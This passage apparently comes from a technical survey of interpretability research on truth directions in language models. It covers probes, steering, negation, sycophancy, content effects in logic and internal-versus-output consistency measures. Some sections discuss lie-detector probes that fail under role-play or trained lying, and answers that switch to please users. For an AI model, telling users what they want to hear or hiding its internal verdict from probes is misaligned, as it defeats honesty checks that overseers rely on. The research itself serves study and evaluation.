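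Fitting a probe to both kinds of statement cancels s, because (g + s) + (g − s) = 2g. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the opposite statements to the training set improved accuracy on other data sets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English.

The probes detected more than how probable a text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, true statements about cities tended to be more probable than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), but true negated statements tended to be less probable than false negated ones (−0.63). Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on data sets where true statements tend to be less probable.

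*Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional pattern in models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Its classifier, which accounts for both directions, was 94% accurate on simple statements. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether g might be a combination of narrower features, which could make it fail on unfamiliar text. Bürger replied that this can't be ruled out, although g had worked on new topics and types of statement.

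### Changing the model's verdict

To test causal use, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled statements about Spanish words, then a third for it to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction to the hidden states at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. On their scale, 0 means that the edit had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as a genuinely true one (or the reverse). These are the results for directions fitted to statements about cities and their negations:

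| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

All three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict that they would differ so much when used to steer the smaller model.

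The edits clearly change the model's verdict, but it is less clear that they do so by changing its representation of truth. A difference-of-means direction fitted to probable and improbable text, with no facts in it, scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the smaller model, and the truth of the Spanish statements in this test correlated with their probability at 0.95. The statements were also all affirmative, so pushing along s could have worked as well as pushing along g. Repeating the test on negated statements would distinguish between s and g, because pushing along s should then have the opposite effect.

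### Six topics and eight models

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the classifiers for the failure on negation, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the cause lies in the model. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on one topic and tested them on negated statements on the same topic, so that only the form changed. The six topics were animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish translations. They tried four kinds of probe (logistic regression, difference of means, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on four Llama models and their chat or instruct versions. They counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUC was above 0.5.

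| Model | Topics with AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The four kinds of probe performed almost identically from Llama-2-13B-Chat upward. This supports Bao and colleagues' view, because a better probe should have helped if the probe were the problem. They also checked that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. On animal classes, all four probes reached an AUC of 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with the same architecture and random weights.

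A probe passed a topic if its AUC was above 0.5, which is a very low bar. A probe that guessed would pass half the topics on average, and would pass at least four of six about a third of the time (22/64, treating the topics as independent). The counts for the middle models are therefore weak evidence unless their AUCs were well above 0.5. Zero passes or six passes are more informative, since guessing would produce each only once in 64 attempts. Zero passes suggests that the probes ranked negated statements backwards, as they would if s were stronger than g.

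The results may also depend on the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues used only the layer in each model where true and false statements separated most clearly. For Llama-2-13B this was layer 13, close to where Marks and Tegmark had found that the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were perpendicular. Those directions aligned in later layers, so the model might have passed on more topics if a later layer had been used. In Llama-2-7B, true and false statements separated clearly only for Spanish translations, so most topics may not have had a clear truth direction to test.

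Bao and colleagues related their results to general capability, measured by standard benchmarks. They did not ask the models whether the statements and their negations were true, so the results don't show that models with a more consistent truth direction give more consistent answers. The eight models also come from one family and form four closely related pairs. Mistral-7B, which they tested separately, fits the trend. Its benchmark scores are between those of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and its probes generalized about as well as the probes for those two models.

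**Conjunctions and disjunctions.** Probes trained on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, also had AUCs above 0.5 on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe could achieve this even if the hidden states did not distinguish "and" from "or". Suppose the hidden state contained only the average truth of the two parts, which is 1 if both are true, 0.5 if one is and 0 if neither is. Within each set, this average would rank every true statement above every false one, so its AUC would be 1.0 on both. But no single cut-off would work for both sets, because a statement with one true part is false with "and" and true with "or". Testing the two sets together would therefore show whether the hidden states distinguish them.

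The same probes also worked on exam and trivia questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they generally outperformed probes trained on MMLU. Bao and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions 20 times each and used a probe to filter the answers. Overall, 55% of the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted and about 20% of those it rejected.

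### General and topic-specific directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between kinds of truth that differ more than these topics do. Their data sets cover definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical truths. Two more data sets involve dishonesty. In one, a model changes its answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they count a true statement as the violation.

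In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to each other. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two dishonesty sets. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of eight earlier probes also failed when the model played a character with false beliefs.

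A probe trained on all the data sets together worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of data usually fails to isolate it. They propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work for every kind of truth to those that work for only one.

However, a joint probe can succeed without any shared feature. Suppose a model encodes truth along (1, 0, 0) for geography, (0, 1, 0) for chemistry and (0, 0, 1) for fiction. These directions are orthogonal, but their sum, (1, 1, 1), classifies all three subjects perfectly. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. Their pretend-dishonest data make it more likely, because a direction that gives true statements a high score on ordinary facts and a low score in that set can't represent literal truth alone. Testing the probe on a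 kind of data excluded from its training would measure generality better than testing it on the kinds included.

Ying and colleagues fit a probe to all the data, removed its direction from every hidden state, and repeated the process to get several perpendicular general directions. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the data set. After removing all of these directions, they fit a new probe to each data set separately. The new directions still worked on their own data sets but were mostly near chance on the others.

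They also used a method called LEACE to remove everything a linear probe could use to recognize one kind of truth. Probes retrained on each of the other kinds still worked on that kind, but no longer transferred to some of the others. This suggests that much of the structure is common to several kinds of truth but not all of them. In a model fitted to the results, subspaces shared by three to six kinds of data had the largest role.

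**Measuring the angle between probes.** Ordinary cosines between the probes' directions predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56, where 1 is perfect prediction). Ying and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 by weighting each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test data, and a and b are the directions of the two probes. If the variance is 100 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −99/101, or about −0.98, so they seem almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about +0.98, because the test data barely vary along the axis on which the probes disagree.

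The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. When one probe is nearly perfect on that data, the weighted cosine should be closely related to the other probe's AUC. Computing it requires a probe fitted to the new topic, so an evaluator can't use it to predict transfer to a topic without labels. But it does show that the ordinary angle between two truth directions can be misleading, as Park and colleagues found for category vectors.

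### Why specific directions steer better

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Topic-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93, respectively.

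The specific directions that worked mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues think this happened because the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy, while the questions tested only facts. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. If the general direction is a sum of specific ones, steering along it also pushes the hidden state in ways unrelated to the question.

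Steering had the largest effect when the model was already confident in the right answer, and almost none when the model favored the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence without reliably correcting its mistakes.

### How post-training sets sycophancy apart

Sycophancy is a form of inconsistency because the model changes its answer to a question when a user states an opinion. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a short biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases. For each switch, they found a matching case with the same question and biography in which the user favored the model's original answer and the model kept it.

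Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected the switches better in base models than in chat models. The AUC was 0.74 for both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for their chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, therefore seems to move the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods. In Qwen models, this pattern appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalized large probe weights more heavily.

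They suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is only correlational, since they did not test whether reversing the change made the model less sycophantic. The chat model's hidden states do distinguish the switched answers, because a probe trained on such cases detects them almost perfectly. But an evaluator using a probe trained on facts would miss most of them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found a similar drop in probes' performance on models that had learned to lie through training.

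### Four standards for belief

The four standards for belief mentioned earlier come from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a later paper by Herrmann and Levinstein. They treat all four as matters of degree and argue that none is enough alone.

To count as accurate, the representation must be mostly right about things the model should know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Most of the directions described here are accurate on simple facts. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled questions, where true answers are usually also widely believed or easy to verify.

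To be coherent, a truth direction must obey logic and probability, cover combinations of statements, and give the same verdict when only the wording changes. The best evidence for this comes from testing the probe on forms of statement it was not fitted to. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's success on all six topics is the strongest such result here, although an AUC just above 0.5 would mean that the probe misclassifies many negated statements.

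Uniformity requires one method of reading truth from the model to work on every subject. A representation fails this standard if its truth direction flips between subjects, as it did for "larger than" and "smaller than" in LLaMA-2-13B. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct meets the standard well across five kinds of truth but poorly on sycophantic answers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the standard as pragmatic. A model might track truth differently on different subjects, but nobody could then tell what it represents as true on a new subject without knowing which method to use. Better tools could find uniformity that single directions miss.

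Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement is that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. Marks and Tegmark's edits are the best evidence of use, while Ying and colleagues' steering results are evidence against the model using the general direction. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what it encodes, so a direction can meet their definition of general truth without meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief.

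None of these experiments tested one direction thoroughly against all four standards. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means direction for statements about cities and their negations in LLaMA-2-70B came closest, but its training data already imposed the right relation between a statement and its negation. A model could have a direction that met every standard and still give contradictory answers, because coherence applies to the internal verdicts and the model may use them only some of the time. Marks and Tegmark checked the model's verdict only on the statement they had edited, so their test doesn't show whether its verdict on the negation would have changed to match.

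## Correlating internal measures with consistency in answers

To find out whether a model's hidden states predict how consistent its answers will be, researchers have to measure the two separately and check whether they vary together. Probing and steering don't show this. Bao and colleagues, for example, measured truth directions but not the models' answers about the same statements. The few studies that make the comparison mostly concern properties related to logical consistency, such as judging arguments regardless of their content or giving the same answer when the formatting changes.

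### Choosing what to compare

Each point in a correlation is one unit of analysis. It can be a model, a question, or a model combined with a prompt.

Testing ten models with six prompts each gives 60 data points, but if each model scores about the same with all six prompts, they provide closer to the evidence of ten independent points than of 60.

The evaluator also needs to choose the layer on one set of items and compute the correlation on another, because trying many layers or measures makes a chance correlation more likely. With ten models, a measure that has no real relationship to consistency has a 5% chance of showing a correlation beyond ±0.63. An evaluator who tried 20 independent measures of this kind would have a 64% chance of finding at least one correlation that strong. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so trying 20 layers is less risky, but the best layer's correlation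 will still look stronger than it is.

Comparing a model's internals with those of a different model is also useful. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) used held-out words to test how well a model's answers predict the similarity of its hidden states. The similarities in other models were already highly informative, and adding the model's own forced-choice answers raised the explained variance (R²) by only 0.022 on average. Adding its free associations raised it by 0.002. The same check would work in the other direction, with hidden states predicting answers. If Gemma's hidden states predict Llama's contradictions as well as Llama's own do, the measure probably reflects which questions are hard more than anything particular to Llama.

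### Separating internal order from capability

More capable models may have more orderly internals and also give more consistent answers, even if neither causes the other. A partial correlation estimates what remains after adjusting for capability. With x for internal order, y for consistency and z for capability, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose internal order and consistency correlate at 0.6, and capability correlates at 0.7 with internal order and 0.8 with consistency. Then

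r_xy·z = (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36) ≈ 0.09

After the adjustment, internal order accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation in consistency, though it seemed to account for 36% of the variation before.

The adjustment depends on how well the evaluator measures capability. If the evaluator uses a benchmark that correlates at 0.9 with actual capability, the two correlations with z shrink to 0.63 and 0.72, and the partial correlation is 0.27. Most of that 0.27 reflects capability that the benchmark missed. The adjustment can also remove too much. If orderly internals are part of what makes a model capable, controlling for capability hides some of their real effect.

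Small samples make these problems worse. An evaluator would need about 86 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, and most studies use between 10 and 32.

Size is a convenient but rough proxy for capability, since two models of the same size can differ greatly. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They tested 38 models on 383 reasoning problems. In models with higher ratings, a larger share of the wrong answers matched fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. The mix of errors therefore changes with capability, which could affect a model's consistency in ways that its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

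*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) analyzes results across models, controlling for size. It covers personality questionnaires, so it illustrates the design but is not evidence about logic. The researchers gave 14 Llama and Qwen models a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked them to fill in others as that student. The larger models exaggerated the correlations between traits found in people. For the internal measure, the researchers fitted a direction for each of 16 traits and checked how well the cosines between directions matched the human correlations.

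Models with a better internal match exaggerated the human correlations more (r = 0.68). Size doesn't explain this, since the correlation was 0.69 after controlling for the logarithm of size, but instruction tuning might. All seven base models scored 0.14 or less on the internal measure, while the instruction-tuned ones scored as high as 0.66. The base version of Qwen 14B scored 0.13 but still exaggerated the human correlations by 28%, compared with 53% for its instruction-tuned version. An evaluator who relied on the internal measure would have expected almost no exaggeration in the base model.

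Question difficulty can also confound the correlation within a single model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on identical tasks and found that the models were right more often on tasks where they repeated the same sequence of actions. Easy tasks could produce both the repetition and the right answers. On tasks of medium difficulty, the more consistent runs were still right more often, by 7 to 34 percentage points. On hard tasks, they were right less often for three of the four models under one scoring method, but there were only 36 such tasks.

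### How plausibility interferes with validity

The strongest evidence that an internal measure predicts a failure of logic concerns content effects. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid if there are any canines, even though its conclusion is false. Because validity depends only on an argument's form, a model that accepts this form when the conclusion is plausible and rejects it when the conclusion is implausible has given two verdicts that can't both be right.

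Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion, covering all 64 classical combinations of premises. Half had true conclusions, which they called plausible, and half had false ones. With A for accuracy, they defined the content effect as

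CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if plausibility fully determines the verdict. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Argument | Conclusion | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
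| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |

For direct answers, the content effect is ½ (0.391 + 0.305) = 0.348.

Bertolazzi and colleagues based their internal measure on the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Their validity direction is the difference between the mean hidden state for arguments the model called valid and the mean for those it called invalid. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, using the model's judgments of whether single statements were true. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.53 to 0.64 in their two main models. The cosines between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated tasks, which involved harmful requests and the order of categories, were between −0.17 and 0.13.

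They then tested whether this cosine predicts the content effect. Ten models, two styles of prompt (direct answer or written reasoning) and three wordings gave 60 combinations. They dropped three in which small models ignored the instruction to reason, which left 57. The fitted regression was

CE = −0.260 + 0.188 × (1 if the answer is direct) + 0.557 × cosine

plus an adjustment for each model. A cosine higher by 0.1 went with a content effect higher by about 0.056. The coefficient of 0.557 was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 1.01, so the relationship could be very weak or almost twice as strong.

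The 57 points come from only ten models in three families, and the regression has no term for capability. Across the models' direct answers, the content effect and accuracy correlate at about −0.87. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, since every error caused by plausibility also lowers accuracy. Still, the regression doesn't show whether the cosine adds any information beyond a general reasoning benchmark. Controlling for model size would not be enough, because Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B are the same size but had content effects of 0.348 and 0.063.

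Another weakness is that Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's verdicts instead of the right answers. A biased model accepts more arguments with plausible conclusions, so subtracting the average hidden state for arguments it judged invalid from the average for those it judged valid leaves some plausibility in the result. If the four combinations of validity and plausibility were equally common, 68% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B accepted when answering directly would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it rejected. Even if hidden states encoded validity and plausibility equally strongly along perpendicular directions, the fitted validity direction would then have a cosine of about 0.48 with the plausibility direction.

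Part of the correlation could therefore arise from the calculation, because a larger content effect mixes more plausibility into the validity direction. This probably does not explain all of it, because with written reasoning the same calculation gives a cosine of only about 0.1, while the measured cosines stayed above 0.5. Refitting the directions with the correct labels would show how much of the correlation remains.

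Steering provides separate evidence that the two representations interact. At some late layers, adding the plausibility direction flipped most verdicts on validity, and adding the validity direction flipped most verdicts on truth. Steering at the most effective layer flipped more than 75% of verdicts in nine of the ten models and about 50% in the tenth, Qwen3-4B. However, "valid" and "true" both express approval, so a general approval direction could produce the same result. The unrelated tasks are a weak control for this, since "hypernym" (the broader of two categories) is no more approving than "hyponym" (the narrower).

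### When the answers change and the alignment does not

Written reasoning cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.096, a drop of 72%. Across models, the cosine between validity and plausibility did not differ significantly between prompts for written reasoning and prompts for direct answers (p = 0.625). In the regression, switching from written reasoning to direct answers raised the content effect as much as a 0.34 increase in the cosine did. The cosine therefore helps to predict which model will have the larger content effect under a given style of prompt, but an evaluator could not have used it to predict that asking for reasoning would remove most of the effect.

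Bertolazzi and colleagues measured hidden states only immediately before the verdict, and they suggest studying how the representations develop over the whole chain of reasoning. The written steps may lead the model to the right verdict even though the directions for "valid" and "true" remain close together at the end.

They also tried to reduce the bias without written reasoning. They took the average hidden state during validity questions, subtracted the average during truth questions, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. The model made almost as many errors as before, but they were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions. An evaluator who measured only the content effect would have overestimated the improvement.

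For Qwen3-14B, the reported gain was much larger, with accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70% and the content effect falling from 0.213 to 0.043. The 96.70% is doubtful because the main results give the same figure for this model with written reasoning, although the appendix gives 98.47% for that setting. The figure equals the average of the four accuracies listed with it for written reasoning, so its use for debiasing may be a copying error. The fall in the content effect doesn't depend on the accuracy figure.

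### A negative result from grammar

A probe can recover structure very well without predicting behavior. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for syntax in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Syntax is only an analogy for logic, but a fairly close one, because a sentence's grammatical links form a tree, as a taxonomy does. Researchers had long used probes to recover that tree from hidden states.

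One of their probes predicts how far apart two words are in the tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links it recovers, such as the link between a subject and its verb. The researchers measured behavior with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

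Across the 32 models, the share of links recovered did not significantly predict the share of pairs passed (p = 0.117), and neither did two other syntax probes (p = 0.157 and 0.998). When the researchers tested 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relationship only for the agreement of words like "himself" and "herself", and only with two of the three probes.

Agarwal and colleagues also controlled for the general quality of hidden states, which plays a role similar to capability. Their control probe ignores syntax and predicts how similar two words of the same type are according to an older set of word vectors. Its score correlated strongly with performance on one of the grammar tests, on irregular word forms. A significant correlation between a syntax probe's score and performance on a single test is therefore weak evidence that syntax explains the result.

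The comparison of individual sentences was just as discouraging. For some of the hardest tests, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered for the grammatical choice. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated coin flips.

These results don't rule out a moderate relationship. The first probe's result corresponds to a correlation of 0.28 (95% confidence interval about −0.08 to 0.57). But a method that leaves this much uncertainty with 32 models would be of little use for ranking ten models. A model may also choose the right verb without using the whole tree, just as it may answer a question about sparrows from memory without using the category of birds.

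### Changing only the format

The study closest to the definition of representational consistency is *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which compares hidden states for the same question in different formats. It uses eight versions of each prompt, which differ only in the spacing and capitalization of labels such as "Question:". These differences don't affect the meaning, so a consistent model should give the same answer to all eight.

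In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two versions of a question were less likely to get the same answer when their hidden states were further apart. The strongest rank correlation between distance and agreement at any layer ranged from −0.31 to −0.64 across tasks. It usually occurred in the middle of the model, between layers 10 and 18. Because the layer was chosen for having the strongest correlation, an evaluator would probably find a weaker one on new questions.

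In Kang and colleagues' account, formatting disturbs the hidden states, and the disturbed states then produce different answers. The correlations fit that account, but they would also fit if formatting affected the hidden states and the answers separately. The more formatting changes there were between two versions, the farther apart their hidden states tended to be (correlations of 0.64 to 0.92) and the less their answers tended to agree (−0.40 to −0.60 in 12 of 17 settings). Counting the changes therefore predicted agreement about as well as the internal measure did.

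A partial correlation gives an idea of what the hidden states add. Suppose the number of changes correlates with internal distance at 0.8, and both correlate with agreement at −0.5. Then the correlation between distance and agreement, after adjusting for the number of changes, is

(−0.5 + 0.4) / √(0.36 × 0.75) ≈ −0.19

These are round values from within the reported ranges, so the true figure for a given task could be higher or lower. Copying hidden states from one version into another and checking whether the answer changes to match would be a better test of the chain.

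The model's confidence was another competitive predictor. The probability of the chosen answer correlated with consistency across all eight versions at 0.30 to 0.67 in 13 of 17 settings. An internal measure would have to beat that to justify the extra work. On negation, however, Li and colleagues found that the first-token confidence of Qwen3.8-27B was nearly useless for identifying incoherent probabilities. How much internal measures could add may depend on the kind of consistency.

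Larger models were more consistent in this study, but higher accuracy did not always come with higher consistency. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions in all eight formats, then tested it on the same questions in new formats. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, but the share of questions with at least one conflicting answer also rose, from 18% to 21%. Controlling for accuracy alone would therefore not account for all of training's effects on consistency.

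### Stable probes and unstable answers

A model can appear far more stable internally than in its answers. Dies and colleagues ran both versions of their stability test, the retrained probe and the prompt, on 21 models. They used true statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They then added statements that were neither true nor false of the real world to those counted as true. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

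The retraction rate is the share of statements that first counted as true and then did not. The table gives the median rates across models. The first four rows come from the models' answers, and the last comes from the retrained probe.

| Added statements | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names resembling real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented names resembling fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
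| All fictional statements | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Only those true within the fiction | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Any of these, according to the probe | below 0.02 | below 0.08 |

For medicines, the probe's rates stayed below 0.04. The order was broadly similar in both versions, and invented names usually caused at least as many retractions as fictional ones. The order was less regular for the probe because its rates were so low that small differences could change it.

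The two versions changed different things, so their results don't establish that the models kept a stable record of the truth and failed to report it. In the probe version, the researchers relabelled the added statements as true and fitted a new probe, leaving the model and its hidden states unchanged. The new probe was also trained on many real truths, including about 1,500 about cities, so it had plenty of information to keep classifying such statements as true. In the other version, the researchers put 100 of the added statements in the prompt before asking about a real one. This changes the hidden states, and the prompt contained no real truths to balance the invented statements.

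The two rates therefore can't be treated as measures of the same disturbance. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe, unchanged, to the hidden states that the model computes after reading the 100 statements. If the probe still classified the city statements as true while the model rejected them, the model's internal states and its answers would be dissociated. If the probe's classifications changed too, the instability would be internal as well.

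Part of the behavioral effect may also come from the answer options. Models could choose "true", "false" or "neither true nor false", and either of the last two counted as a retraction. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model may be more likely to choose "neither" without treating the real statement as false. A similar order for whole groups of statements also doesn't establish that the same individual statements were unstable in both versions, which an evaluator would need to know to flag doubtful answers.

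### Predicting which beliefs will move

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, does compare individual statements. It defines the stability of a believed statement P as the share of other statements x, among those the model doesn't reject, that leave P above a threshold:

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

A probe estimates the probability that a statement P is true given another statement x, using the model's hidden state for a sentence of the form "Given x, P". The threshold t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as true. If the probability of "Oslo is in Norway" stays above t given 150 of 200 other statements, its stability is 0.75. One of the remaining 50 might be "Oslo is in Sweden", if the model hasn't ruled that out.

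Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a statement's probability alone explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in stability for the median model, depending on the subject. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, since models tended to agree on which statements were unusually stable or fragile. That agreement could come from the models' knowledge or from something simpler, such as the wording of the statements.

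For the behavioral test, the researchers paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times and recorded how far the probability of its first answer moved. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability moved more, on average, for the less stable statements. Differences in capability between models don't confound this comparison, because both statements in a pair were tested on the same model. Stability also had no consistent relationship with model size.

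The effect was small, however. The median difference in movement was between 0.011 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval was entirely positive in 11 of the 36 combinations and entirely negative in one, and it included zero in the other 24. The 30 positive results are also weaker evidence than 30 independent results would be, because the same 12 models and sets of statements recur across the combinations.

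Matching on the probe's probability doesn't guarantee that the model was equally confident in its first answers, so it's unclear whether stability still helps once that confidence is matched. A model can also show movement without contradicting itself, for example by going from 95% to 85% confident in the same answer, or by becoming more confident. Resistance isn't always good, since a model that keeps a false belief whatever anyone tells it is very stable. The study supports a modest link between internal relations among statements and how answers respond to pressure, but it didn't test whether stable beliefs lead to fewer violations of negation or transitivity.

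### The missing test for category geometry

No published study appears to have correlated hierarchical orthogonality with the consistency of inheritance answers, either across models or across categories within one model. Sobotka and colleagues came closest, using made-up taxonomies, but they did not test whether models with a clearer internal taxonomy extended properties more reliably.

Their setup would suit such a test because they trained models of several sizes from different starting points and repeated most experiments with three sets of invented words. Models that had seen more ordinary text before the new taxonomy generalized along it more strongly. A researcher could measure orthogonality in each model and check whether it predicts generalization after adjusting for size and earlier training.

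Existing studies of real categories are harder to reuse. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* includes only items whose parent category the model identifies correctly, which removes the failures that an internal measure would have to predict. Models may also differ too little in orthogonality for a correlation to appear. If word co-occurrence is enough to create the geometry, as Nava and Wyart argue, most models trained on large amounts of English text should have it, including those that reason poorly about categories.

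Comparing categories within one model might be more informative. The researcher would measure how far each category's vectors depart from hierarchical orthogonality, using separate samples of words for parent and child. The model would then answer questions about invented properties of each category's members. The analysis would have to adjust for how common the words are and how similar each member is to its category.

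Even a positive result would be limited, because prompts can change how a model groups things. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models with about a billion parameters on one taxonomy, then prompted them with examples that grouped the same entities differently. With more examples, the models began to extend new properties according to the groups in the prompt instead of the groups they had learned. Park and colleagues' measure of orthogonality uses only the output vectors, so it would have stayed the same and could not have predicted the switch.

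## Finding where a correct internal verdict is lost

A model can answer wrongly because it never worked out the right answer, or because it worked it out but lost it between its hidden states and its text. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the text alone or from a correlation between internals and answers. The evaluator can find out by measuring performance on the same items at several points between the hidden states and the text, and looking for where it drops.

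### Four measurements on the same items

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, turn this idea into a procedure for yes-or-no questions. For each item in a set with known answers, the evaluator records:

1. the score of a linear probe on a hidden state
2. the logit margin between YES and NO
3. the forced choice, which is YES if the margin is positive and NO otherwise
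4. the free text, which is whatever the model writes when nothing restricts it

If performance drops between the probe and the margin, the hidden states contain the verdict but the model's answer direction doesn't fully capture it. A drop between the margin and the forced choice means the margin ranks the items well but zero is the wrong threshold. A drop between the forced choice and the free text means the model writes something other than the answer with the higher logit.

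Suppose two valid arguments have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 1. The margin ranks them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but the model answers YES to all four and gets half wrong. Answering YES only when the margin is above 3 would make all four answers correct. If the valid arguments had margins of 5 and 1 and the invalid ones 4 and 2, the AUC would be 0.5 and no threshold would separate the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

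AUC and accuracy are on different scales, so an AUC of 0.9 followed by an accuracy of 0.8 need not be a drop at all. If the scores of valid and invalid items follow two normal curves of equal width, and half the items are valid, the best accuracy that a single threshold can reach is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.887 then allows about 80% accuracy, and an AUC of 0.964 allows about 90%.

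Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers can be no better than guessing:

| Regime | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Concealed | high | near 0.5 | reading the hidden states |
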